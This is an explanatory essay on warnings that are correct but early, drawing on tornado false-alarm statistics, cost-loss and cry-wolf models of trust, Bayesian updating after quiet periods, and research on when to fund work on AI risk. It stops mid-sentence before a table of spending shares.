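# When correct warnings arrive too early and what mistimed risk advocacy costs

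## What it means for a warning to be right but early

A warning tells people that harm may be coming while they can still do something about it. Weather services warn of tornadoes, epidemiologists of new viruses, and economists of crashes. Researchers mostly judge a warning by whether the harm came. By that test, a warning given years too soon still counts as right, even though the people who gave it may have lost their audience, money or position by the time the danger arrives. People in meteorology, public health, finance, climate policy and, lately, AI debate how large those losses are and whether better timing would reduce them.

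### Hits, misses and errors of time

Tornado warnings illustrate the basic terms well because the US National Weather Service issues thousands a year, each for a stated area and period. Lead time is the gap between the warning and the event. A false alarm is a warning with no event in that area and period, and a missed alarm is an event with no warning. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. It was 75% for American tornado warnings in 2008, according to Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson's *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes*. Forecasters accept some of these false alarms deliberately, warning in doubtful cases because they believe the public forgives a false alarm more readily than a missed tornado. At a given level of skill, they can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

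A warning is right but early when the danger it describes does arrive, but later than the warning said or its audience understood. If warnings are scored only as hits or misses, it counts as a false alarm, because the period it covered ended before the event happened.

This crude scoring treats very different false alarms alike. Of the 13,593 tornado false alarms that Hannah Barnes and colleagues examined from 2000 to 2004, 31.6% fell on days when the local forecast office confirmed no tornado in its territory, and the rest fell on days when it confirmed at least one. On 15 September 2004, as Hurricane Ivan approached the coast, the Tallahassee office issued 70 false alarms, but its territory also had 18 confirmed tornadoes. The Nashville office issued 40 on 18 February 2000, a day with no tornadoes in its territory and no reports of high winds or large hail in central and eastern Tennessee.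 A plain count of false alarms wrongly makes Tallahassee's day look worse than Nashville's.

Lindsey Barnes and colleagues argued in 2007 that a warning that misses by two minutes should be graded differently from one that misses by two hours. As Hannah Barnes and colleagues summarise it, the 2007 scale classes events as unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned or falsely warned, depending on how far the warning erred in time, place and intensity. For example, a town that is warned of a weak tornado but hit by a violent one is under-warned, while the reverse is over-warning.

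Graded this way, a warning that was right but early has a large error in timing and small errors in place and intensity. The grades don't measure how much timing error people can tolerate, which depends on what they have to do to heed the warning. Sheltering in a basement for two extra hours takes up an evening, while staying out of the stock market for five extra years can end an investor's career.

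### Four histories that look alike

If the date of a predicted disaster passes and nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong because there was never any danger, or early because the danger was real and still coming. People may have heeded the warning and prevented the disaster. Or the danger may have been real and nobody stopped it, but by luck the disaster didn't happen. All four cases look the same on the day, and only later evidence can distinguish them.

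Showing that a warning was wrong takes more than a quiet day. Somebody has to produce evidence that the hazard wasn't there, and this turns out to be hard. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), collected 88 health and environmental cases that other writers had called false alarms, and checked each against later scientific reviews. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk was not real. Four cases passed:

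- the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976
- the 1977 decision to require warning labels on saccharin
- the US Food and Drug Administration's reluctance to allow food irradiation
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that never came back

About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. One was acid rain, which critics had called little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states. The science on another third was still unsettled.

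The 88 cases came from lists of supposed false alarms, not from a count of all warnings, so four out of 88 can't be read as a false-alarm ratio under 5%. The test also favors warnings, because one can't be counted as a false alarm while the evidence remains unclear. Hansen and Tickner do show that critics often declare a warning wrong before the evidence is in.

A warning was early if the danger later arrives in roughly the way the warning described. An economist who predicts a crash from inflation wasn't early if a crash comes ten years later from bank failures. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first reports of injury from radiation to 1896, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar warning about CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that destroy ozone, to 1974. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica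 eleven years after the CFC warning. Asbestos dust, by contrast, was already injuring people in 1898, so that warning was early only relative to the people who should have acted on it. Before a danger arrives, the most anyone can do to tell an early warning from a wrong one is check whether the conditions that would cause the danger are developing.

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention makes the danger look exaggerated afterwards. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), who call it the "prevention paradox", explain in *Mechanics of pandemics* how it works in an epidemic. If a disease puts many of the people it infects in hospital and beds are scarce, a government has to keep infections very low. Hardly anyone then knows a sick person, so the restrictions look like an overreaction.

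We can judge whether a warning that people heeded was right by comparing the places that acted with places that did not. Contreras and colleagues note that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, few people in regions with successful controls knew anyone who had caught the disease, while many people in regions that acted late knew of infections or severe cases first-hand. For a technical danger, the comparison is with machines that nobody fixed, which is why people still argue about the year 2000 computer repairs.

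The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that it is unjust to mock prophets of doom when the disaster doesn't come, because they speak up in order to stop it. "To have been wrong may be their merit," Jonas wrote, in a passage that Dinneen (2014) quotes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*. The "may" is important because anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it, including people who warned of nothing real. The claim deserves belief when there is a record of what people did in response to the warning, and a comparison group that did not take those actions.

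It is even harder to show that people escaped a danger by luck, because luck leaves neither a repair record nor a later disaster. Near misses are the best evidence. A household near Tallahassee that saw no tornado on the day of Hurricane Ivan can look at the 18 that touched down around it. One-off dangers have no similar events nearby to compare, so the best guide is to calculate how much a quiet day should change anyone's estimate of the risk.

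The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories about Vladimir Putin that start out equally plausible. Under the first, each new type of weapon that the United States gives Ukraine carries a 2% chance that Putin uses a tactical nuclear weapon. Under the second, the chance is zero. If the United States sends three new types and Putin doesn't use a nuclear weapon, the odds move only from 50–50 to roughly 48.5–51.5, because that outcome had a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%, under the first theory. If the first theory had instead put the chance at 98% each time, its probability would fall to about one in 125,000. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people should therefore lose trust more slowly in someone who gave it a low probability than in someone who gave it a high one.

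*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a forum post, likewise argues that the villagers shouldn't dismiss the boy if the wolf doesn't come after a single alarm. That's right for one alarm, but repeated alarms without a wolf can count against his estimate. If his 5% is accurate and each night is independent, the chance of twenty alarms without a wolf is about 36%. For sixty alarms it is under 5%, and by then the villagers have decent grounds for thinking his number is too high.

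### Speaking, spending and binding

People can respond to a possible danger by speaking about it, spending money on it, or imposing binding rules, and they can mistime one of these without mistiming the others. A scientist might be right to speak when a ban would be absurd. People arguing about "alarmism" tend to treat the three as one.

A public warning can do harm even when it leads to no regulation. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies later found no such link. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so Hansen and Tickner class the episode as an "unregulated alarm" and don't count it among their four false positives. But British parents had heard the alarm, and vaccination rates fell.

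Binding rules vary in strictness. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal, so a ban might have replaced one danger with another. The Department of Agriculture instead required less nitrite, along with an additive that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable levels of those compounds. The rule would have done little harm even if the cancer worry had turned out to be groundless.

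Of the harms a mistimed warning can do, people seem to fear lost credibility most. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, who were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks. They expected that, if the risk did not materialise, others would see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. This is evidence of what people fear, and whether audiences actually punish false alarms (the "cry-wolf effect") has to be measured separately. States can lose credibility too. According to an article in *Small Wars Journal*, a government that believes a false warning of attack mobilises money and forces for nothing, and the damage to its international credibility may be worse than the waste.

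Attention and political capital are also limited. Officials who spend a year on one danger have less time for the others, and a minister who has forced through one unpopular measure may not be able to pass another. The measure itself can also do harm. The 1976 swine flu campaign caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

The costs of acting early get too much weight in arguments because they are easier to see than the costs of waiting. The European Environment Agency points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act tend to be vague, spread out and far off.

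Money spent in response to an early warning mostly gains time, and the value of that time depends on how the danger grows. An epidemic in a population without immunity grows exponentially. If each infected person infects R others, then after k missed rounds of infection the outbreak is about R<sup>k</sup> times as large. With R at 2, a government that waits five rounds faces an outbreak about 32 times as large. There is much less reason to hurry when a danger grows slowly or visibly.

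Waiting for certainty has also led to failures. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that military planners who count on an unambiguous warning risk disaster. But early preparations have to be maintained until they are needed, or most of the head start is lost. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (Witek and Schwartz, 2022) found that preparedness built up after earlier outbreaks had eroded in the United States and Canada before Covid-19 arrived.

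### Predictions with and without dates

A dated prediction names a time by which the event will happen, so everyone can see if it fails. If a forecaster predicts an event by 2020 and it happens in 2022, the prediction was nearly right, but people may have stopped listening to the forecaster by then.

A warning that gives no date isn't proved false when the harm comes later than expected. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a doctor tells a patient that nobody knows whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, so the patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor's warnings were all true, because surviving a dose doesn't change what the doctor knew beforehand. If the doctor had instead said that each dose would kill the patient, the first three warnings would have been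 false.

Critics make a different complaint about undated warnings, that the author has said the same thing for years and nothing could prove it wrong. Sometimes the complaint is fair. Alexander concedes that the doctor's defence works only where the danger must arrive eventually and grows more likely over time, as with rising drug doses or an ageing politician's health. The defence doesn't work for a pundit who announces before every election that the winners will abolish democracy, since nothing makes that outcome inevitable. In real disputes, the two sides often disagree about which kind of danger they face.

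Attaching a probability and a date to a warning, such as a 10% chance by 2030, makes it partly testable. A single outcome can't refute the forecast, but a long series of such forecasts can be scored against what happened. If a danger can occur only once, no such series exists, and readers have to judge the forecaster by their record on other questions.

AI has made this problem pressing in 2026. People have warned for years that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and systems have since become far more capable without causing a catastrophe. Some critics count each harmless generation of systems as another failed prediction. Alexander replies that these generations are like the doctor's harmless doses of 100, 250 and 500 mg. Governments and companies have to decide what to say, fund and require before this argument is settled.

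## How likely must a danger be before a warning is worth giving?

Weather forecasters' standard method is to compare the cost of protecting people with the loss they would suffer unprotected. This comparison often justifies warning about events that probably won't happen, but it gets more complicated once people start to ignore warnings.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C whether or not the event strikes, and an unprotected person loses L if it does. If the event has probability p, an unprotected person loses pL on average. Protection is therefore cheaper on average when p is greater than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. In the simplest model, this ratio is also the best warning threshold, meaning the probability above which a forecaster should warn.

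Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put rough dollar values on Aesop's fable. When the boy shouts, six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, so the cost of a warning, C, is $60. A wolf that nobody chases off kills three sheep worth $200 each, so the loss, L, is $600. C/L is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%.

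If all his alarms are close to that 10% mark, about nine in ten will be false. The villagers still break even, because ten trips cost them $600 and save $600 worth of sheep. In the fable, they give up after two or three wasted trips. Roulston and Smith say the villagers refused to tolerate a false-alarm ratio of about 67% (their term is "false alarm rate"), so at these prices the villagers gave up too soon.

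Nine false alarms in ten is the worst case. If the boy's estimates ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, the average chance of a wolf when he raised the alarm would be 55%, so only 45% of his alarms would be false. The same threshold can therefore produce very different shares of false alarms, depending on how often the forecaster has strong evidence.

The village example also assumes that running up the hill saves every sheep. If it saved only half of them, the villagers would get half as much for their $60, and the threshold would double to 20%.

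Engineers still use this reasoning. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) sets its threshold where the cost of an unnecessary response equals the expected cost of failure. A collapse usually costs far more than a traffic jam, so the method triggers a warning while the risk of failure is still fairly low. The threshold holds only for the assumed costs, which vary by region. For floods, *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) cites an estimate that protective action costs about 2% of the damage it can avoid. By the cost-loss rule, a 2% chance of a flood would justify a warning.

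Actual weather services can be far more reluctant to warn. When Roulston and Smith wrote, the UK Met Office used a probability threshold of 60% for its "early warnings" of severe weather. A simple cost-loss calculation can't easily justify a threshold that high, so they asked whether the public's dislike of false alarms could.

### When false alarms reduce compliance

Their model adds a compliance rate q, the chance that people act when warned. The average cost of a warning is then qC + (1 − q)pL, because those who act pay C for protection and the rest face an expected loss of pL.

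Low compliance alone doesn't change how likely a danger must be to justify a warning. If half the villagers always stay in bed, each alarm takes half as much effort and prevents half as much loss, so the boy should still shout when the chance of a wolf is 10%. The threshold changes only if his own false alarms affect how many people come.

Roulston and Smith began with the simplest version of that idea and set compliance equal to the threshold. A forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% compliance, and one who waits for 90% gets 90%. They also assumed that forecast probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%. If protection costs almost nothing, their formulas give these results:

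| Warning threshold | False-alarm ratio | Events that get a warning | Compliance | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 5% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

With a warning threshold of 10%, the forecaster catches nearly every event, but hardly anybody listens. Raising the threshold to 90% gets nearly everybody to listen, but most events then happen without a warning. If t is the threshold, warnings cover 1 − t² of the events and a share t of people act on them, so the share of losses avoided is t(1 − t²). This share is largest where its slope, 1 − 3t², is zero, so the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which is close to the Met Office's 60%.

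Using the village's prices barely changes the best threshold, which is 59% when C/L is 0.1. In this village, where a wolf comes every other day on average, the villagers would lose $300 a day without warnings. If the boy shouted whenever the chance of a wolf reached 10% and everyone obeyed, they would lose $57 a day, counting both wasted time and dead sheep. If compliance equals the threshold, they lose $276 when he shouts at 10% and $199 when he waits for 59%. So the boy should wait, but this saves less than half of what shouting at 10% would save if everyone obeyed.

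Real audiences may be more or less forgiving than this. To cover the range, Roulston and Smith set q = t<sup>λ</sup>, where λ (lambda) measures how badly people react to false alarms. At λ = 0 everyone always complies, so the ordinary cost-loss rule applies. A forecaster who warns at 30% gets 79% compliance if λ is 0.2, but only 3% if λ is 3. They also stopped assuming that all forecast probabilities were equally likely, since forecasters of extreme weather seldom have a confident forecast, and used a computer to search for the best thresholds.

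Raising the threshold helped most when protection was cheap, confident forecasts were fairly common and people were only moderately intolerant of false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01 and λ around 0.2, the best threshold was about 30% instead of 1%, and using it cut the average cost by more than half. With a ratio of 0.1 the biggest saving was about 30%, and with a ratio of 0.5 raising the threshold saved little under any conditions.

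The correction also mattered little when λ was high and confident forecasts were rare. People then responded only when the forecaster was nearly certain, which almost never happened. Roulston and Smith inferred that the Met Office's 60% implied a λ above 1, and perhaps above 3 for extreme events. In that range, raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5%. People who warn of rare catastrophes are often in this position, because a confident forecast may never come.

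Roulston and Smith advised forecasters to publish the probability and let people decide for themselves. A forecaster who only says "storm tomorrow" has already made assumptions about other people's costs and their tolerance for false alarms. A comment on *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* similarly argues that villagers who panic when the boy reports a 5% chance have misunderstood him, but that they will understandably come to ignore him, as people ignore car alarms, if he shouts "wolf" every time the chance passes 5%.

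### Waiting for a clearer signal

A forecaster can often avoid false alarms by waiting for better evidence, but waiting leaves less time to respond. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) presents a method for choosing warning thresholds that accounts for this tradeoff. It combines models of the signals, how people respond given their memory of past alerts, and the consequences.

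Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, later explained the idea with a smoke alarm. People switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, but one that isn't sensitive enough sounds only after the fire has spread too far. The right setting is one that people will respond to and that still gives them time to get out. Missed alarms also damage trust, so a forecaster who is very cautious about issuing warnings doesn't necessarily keep an audience. Paté-Cornell concluded that setting the threshold requires a value judgment about how to weigh false alarms against missed ones.

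Earthquake alerts have the same problem on a scale of seconds. In a hypothetical case from Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, sending alerts at the first sign of a quake can give people as much as 48 seconds of warning, at the risk of more false alarms. If managers wait until they know the quake's size, people get 8 seconds, which may be enough to get under a table but not to stop a train.

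A rockslide at Preonzo in Switzerland shows how a warning can be right but early even with good instruments. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2015) reconstructed the forecasts in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*. On 6 May 2012, most of the sensors on the slope indicated a collapse the next day. The authorities evacuated the area on 7 May and called it off a day later, when the rock slowed down. On 14 May, ten of the twelve available sensors again indicated a collapse the next day, and this time about 300,000 cubic metres of rock came down.

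Waiting was risky too, because the moving rock destroyed the sensors. Sättele and colleagues estimated that each sensor had a 40% chance of having failed by the day before the collapse. They then simulated a cautious decision-maker, who evacuated when 20% of the sensors forecast a collapse for the next day or when fewer than six still worked. A more relaxed one waited until 50% forecast a collapse or fewer than three still worked. The relaxed one spent less on evacuations, but never had more than an 85% chance of getting people out on the right day.

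### Trust after a run of false alarms

Roulston and Smith's villagers have a fixed attitude to false alarms. In real life trust changes, so a forecaster's mistakes this year affect what happens in the next flood. Sawada and colleagues modelled this for a town behind a levee. In the basic version, trust is measured from 0 to 1, rising by 0.1 after a correct warning and falling by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. Memory of past floods jumps after a damaging flood and then halves every 25 years. Preparedness is the average of trust and memory. A fully prepared town that gets a warning avoids 80% of the damage, and a half-prepared one avoids about 55%.

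In one simulated history from an earlier version of the paper, *Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021), a string of false alarms between years 430 and 440 reduced the town's trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a severe flood in year 452, but it still did more damage than in a version of the model where trust didn't matter.

In this model, quiet years without a warning leave trust unchanged. Trust recovers only when forecasters correctly warn of a flood, so the forecasters in year 440 couldn't regain it by keeping silent. Forecasters who warn of a flood a year too soon and don't repeat the warning lose trust twice, first for the false alarm and again when the flood comes in a year with no warning.

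Even when Sawada and colleagues assumed free protection and accurate forecasts, very low warning thresholds did harm, because false alarms made later floods more damaging. The best threshold depended on whether false alarms or misses reduced trust more. It was higher when a false alarm reduced trust by 0.8 and a miss by 0.1 than when these values were reversed.

Trust mattered most in towns with high levees and few floods, where people had little memory of floods to keep them prepared and forecasters had few chances to prove themselves. Roulston and Smith found little gain from adjusting the threshold when events were rare and people were intolerant of false alarms. But their rare events were also hard to forecast with confidence, whereas Sawada and colleagues gave the high-levee town accurate forecasts. Forecasters can protect their reputation by warning selectively only if they can distinguish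 likely events from unlikely ones.

Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their trust equation. They chose the steps of 0.1 and 0.8 to see what would happen.

### How far a quiet period should lower belief

In the flood model, trust drops by the same amount after every false alarm, whatever probability the forecaster gave. A careful listener would adjust for that probability. If a warner puts the risk at h in each period and is right, the probability of n quiet periods is (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>. After n quiet periods, the listener should multiply the odds that the warner is right, as opposed to there being no danger at all, by that factor.

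In Scott Alexander's Ukraine example, where h was 2%, three quiet steps lowered even odds only to 48.5%. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* also describes a pundit who puts the chance that an election winner becomes a dictator at 90%. A listener who thinks the chance is practically zero, but considers the pundit equally likely to be right, should start at about 45%. After three harmless elections, which had only a one-in-a-thousand chance under the pundit's theory, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09%.

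These examples have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of the event in the next period stays the same as long as it hasn't happened yet. The rate rises in Alexander's examples of drug doses and ageing politicians, and Alexander expects it to rise for AI too. Alexander admits dismissing worries about Joe Biden's mind in 2024 because similar claims in 2020 and 2022 had looked wrong. At a risk of roughly 4% a year for someone of that age, there was about an 8% chance that Biden's condition had changed in the two years since Alexander last checked.

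A rising hazard rate can make a danger more worrying even as the person who warned of it loses credibility. Suppose a warner says that the risk is 1% at the first step and doubles at each step after that, and a listener thinks it equally likely that the warner is right and that there is no risk at all. The listener's estimate for the first step is 0.5%. If nothing happens in the first three steps, the listener's belief in the warner should fall to about 48%, but the warner's figure for the fourth step is 8%, so the listener's estimate should rise to almost 4%. If the warner had claimed a constant 2% risk, the listener's estimate would have fallen from 1% to just under 1%.

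Anyone who gives a warning can say that the danger is growing, and a few steps without harm can't test the claim. The listener needs other evidence that conditions are getting worse.

NASA once had such evidence for the space shuttle. In 1990 Paté-Cornell and a student, Paul Fischbeck, estimated a chance of about 1 in 1,000 per flight that heat-shield tile failures would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA apparently found this too pessimistic, because several flights had since lost no tiles. A contractor recalculated the risk, counting only tiles lost in flight. There had been one in the first 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it rose back to about 1 in 1,000.

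Those 68 flights could hardly have settled the matter. If the risk was 1 in 1,000 per flight, there was a 93% chance of getting through them without a tile disaster, and if it was 1 in 3,000, a 98% chance. Paté-Cornell thought the contractor had picked the wrong sign to watch. Technicians had already found tiles that were barely stuck on, which were evidence of danger before any tile fell off. The shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 after debris hit its heat shield. The debris seems to have first struck a reinforced carbon part of the wing that the 1990 study hadn't generally covered, so the accident doesn't cleanly confirm the study.

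### Forgiving false alarms and doubting the warner

The researcher Katja Grace thinks people should tolerate far more false alarms than they do. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, it is worth making up to ninety-nine wasted trips to stop one attack. Grace worries that people who see real dangers keep quiet because they think they will get only one chance to raise the alarm. Grace proposes collecting and scoring all the predictions a person or movement has made, instead of mocking them each time a predicted disaster doesn't happen.

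Scoring forecasts works well for identifying people who exaggerate risks, but poorly for distinguishing those who correctly give disasters a small chance from those who dismiss them entirely. A common method squares the gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then averages the results, so lower scores are better. Suppose one of twenty possible disasters happens. A forecaster who gave each of them a 50% chance scores 0.25, one who correctly gave each 5% scores 0.0475, and one who gave each 0% scores 0.05. Because the last two scores are so close, it would take a very long record to show that the forecaster who gave warnings was more useful than the one who dismissed every danger.

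Grace's calculation also assumes that the person giving a warning and the person acting on it value things the same way. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, studied a game in which their values can differ. An authority sees a danger signal and decides whether to order an evacuation, and a person in the building decides whether to leave. Each has their own cost-loss ratio. An office worker who would lose a day's pay may leave only if the chance of real danger is at least 10%, while the authority would order everyone out at 3%.

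The worker can reasonably ignore an order to leave if it is based on a poor detector. Suppose a real threat exists 1% of the time and the detector is right 90% of the time. By the formula in the paper, the chance of a real threat when the signal sounds is only 8%, so the worker stays. If the detector is right 99% of the time, the chance is 50%, and the worker leaves. Rigos and colleagues conclude that better detection can prevent much of the harm from the cry-wolf effect. They also see benefits in announcing drills beforehand.

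Listeners may also doubt the warner's motives, and even a good record doesn't fully prove good faith. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose aims are uncertain. Giving accurate information builds the adviser's credibility, and a dishonest adviser may at some point gain by using that credibility to deceive. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) write that in such models the adviser usually builds trust early, then exploits it and destroys it.

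A simple example shows how much suspicion is reasonable. Suppose the villagers are 80% sure the boy is honest. An honest boy's alarms are right one time in five, and a dishonest boy's never are. At the first alarm the chance of a wolf is 16%, so the villagers should go. After seven false alarms, the chance at the next one is 9%, which is below their 10% threshold, so they should stay at home. An honest boy has a 21% chance of starting with seven false alarms, so the villagers could stop responding to him through bad luck, without anyone being foolish. That is still much more patience than Grace sees in practice.

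Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, found that an adviser can lose reputation by giving correct advice. Suppose a listener suspects that an adviser always favors one answer, such as "danger". Biased advisers give that answer more often than honest ones, so giving it makes the adviser look more biased. In Morris's model this happens even if the danger turns out to be real, although the outcome can affect how much reputation the adviser loses. An honest adviser who wants people to listen next time therefore has a reason to say that all is well. If advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice carries no information.

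Morris wrote about advisers in general, and the result depends on the listener suspecting a bias in a particular direction. Listeners seem most likely to suspect people who are known for warning about a single danger, or whose income depends on it. They have some reason to stay suspicious, because the fear of losing credibility also makes biased advisers behave better.

Listeners should also be wary of claims that nothing could prove wrong. If a quiet decade fits a warner's theory just as well as it fits the view that there is no danger, it gives listeners no reason to trust the warner either less or more. Someone who cares mainly about their reputation has good reason to prefer such claims, so a listener can fairly ask what would prove a warning wrong.

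### What the models cannot settle

The best threshold depends heavily on λ, and nobody has a reliable value for it. If protection costs almost nothing and forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best threshold under Roulston and Smith's formulas is √(λ/(λ + 2)). This is zero when λ is zero, 16% when λ is 0.05, 30% when λ is 0.2 and 77% when λ is 3. Even an audience that is only slightly put off by false alarms can therefore justify a much higher threshold, at least when confident forecasts are common.

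We can't infer λ from the Met Office's 60% figure. At most, it reflects how intolerant of false alarms forecasters believed the public to be, and they may have chosen it for other reasons. Sawada and colleagues note that studies of how people actually respond to false alarms have given mixed results.

There may be no single best threshold for giving a warning. Roulston and Smith called the link between false alarms and compliance "poorly understood" and pointed out that people copy their neighbours, so a whole street may stay or leave together. They added that compliance may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would keep changing.

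All these calculations also average over many warnings. The villagers can accept nine wasted trips because the benefit of the tenth outweighs them, and a weather service can learn from thousands of storms. Someone warning of a catastrophe that can happen only once has no such record for estimating p or λ, and a value of λ measured on tornado warnings may not apply.

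## When to start spending on a risk whose date is unknown

A forecaster can use a warning threshold to decide when to speak. Someone with money or staff to devote to a distant danger has more options, because they can do some kinds of work now, leave others for later and invest what they don't spend. Several researchers have analyzed this choice for AI, whose worst dangers might arrive in a few years or not for many decades.

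### Building general resources first

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

Ord's reason for starting work later is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take or how to tackle it. A researcher who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safe may then find that another danger mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the same problem anyway. Someone who started later would have had a better idea of which problem to pick.

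Against this, Ord gives four reasons for working early. Course setting means checking whether a whole effort is heading the wrong way and redirecting it if necessary. If a movement is training specialists in one danger when it needs generalists, it gains more by switching this year than in ten years' time. Self-improvement means acquiring a lasting ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, which people usually take at the start of a career so that they have longer to use it. Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few percent real interest buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth means that some steps have to wait for others, as builders can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth. Ord is least sure about this last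 effect, because the business examples involve delays of a couple of years at most, which doesn't justify starting thirty years ahead.

Ord concluded that people should first build up general resources, such as money, political influence and supporters, and leave most research on specific dangers for later. Poor foresight does less harm to general resources because people can turn them to whatever problem proves most urgent. Specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have produced ten times as much value. These figures are guesses, and they assume plenty of time. Ord based the time left, 25 to 35 years, on a survey of 174 experts whose median answer gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the leading AI researchers surveyed.

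Even so, Ord wanted some specific research straight away. People needed it to find out whether the danger was credible, to interest academics and to keep a movement going, since supporters would lose interest if everything stayed abstract.

### Preparing for an early date

Only people working now can prepare for a danger that arrives in ten years, while many others will have the chance to work on one that arrives in fifty. Owen Cotton-Barratt used this point in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) to argue for more specific research in the short term.

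The argument depends on diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the work done. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra researcher helps about a hundred times as much in the smaller field.

Cotton-Barratt compared research aimed at scenarios where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with research aimed at scenarios where it arrives in the five decades after that. He put median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute into two simple models.

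The direct-value model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do in future. It multiplies three ratios:

- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later.
- Work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came soon, because people can see a near danger more clearly.
- The problem would get ten times as much work in total if AI came later, so by the logarithm rule an extra unit of work counts for ten times as much if AI comes soon.

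The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much, although the scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

At the opposite extreme, the growth model assumes that work attracts more work, so anyone who raises the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on. By the logarithm rule, that 1% is worth the same whenever AI arrives, but adding it is easier where less work has been done. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenario was worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one.

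Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two. But the estimates varied so much that the direct-value model gives 0.12 with all the lowest ones and 153 with all the highest. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. The models support a fairly modest claim, that the early scenario deserved serious work even though most people thought it unlikely.

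Cotton-Barratt also saw why people might avoid that work. If there is a 1% chance that AI comes soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will most likely seem to have wasted their time. A large programme that sounded confident about an early date could also look silly when the date passed, making it harder to get attention for the more likely later scenario. Cotton-Barratt thought people could guard against this, but didn't say how.

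### How fast to spend the money

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents a model for planning when to spend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can. In the model, a single funder controls all the money effective altruism has set aside for AI risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and careers.

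Each year the funder spends some money on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. Under Cook's guesses, doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years. One reason is that the developers the funder influences may fall behind their rivals.

The funder's preparedness consists of research and influence. The chance that AGI turns out well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, further efforts achieve a lot, and then the gains level off. A computer searches for the plan with the best chance of success, averaged over AGI's possible arrival dates.

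The best plan depends on the median date for AGI and on how hard it is to make AGI safe. These are the approximate shares of its money that the funder should spend each year until 2030:

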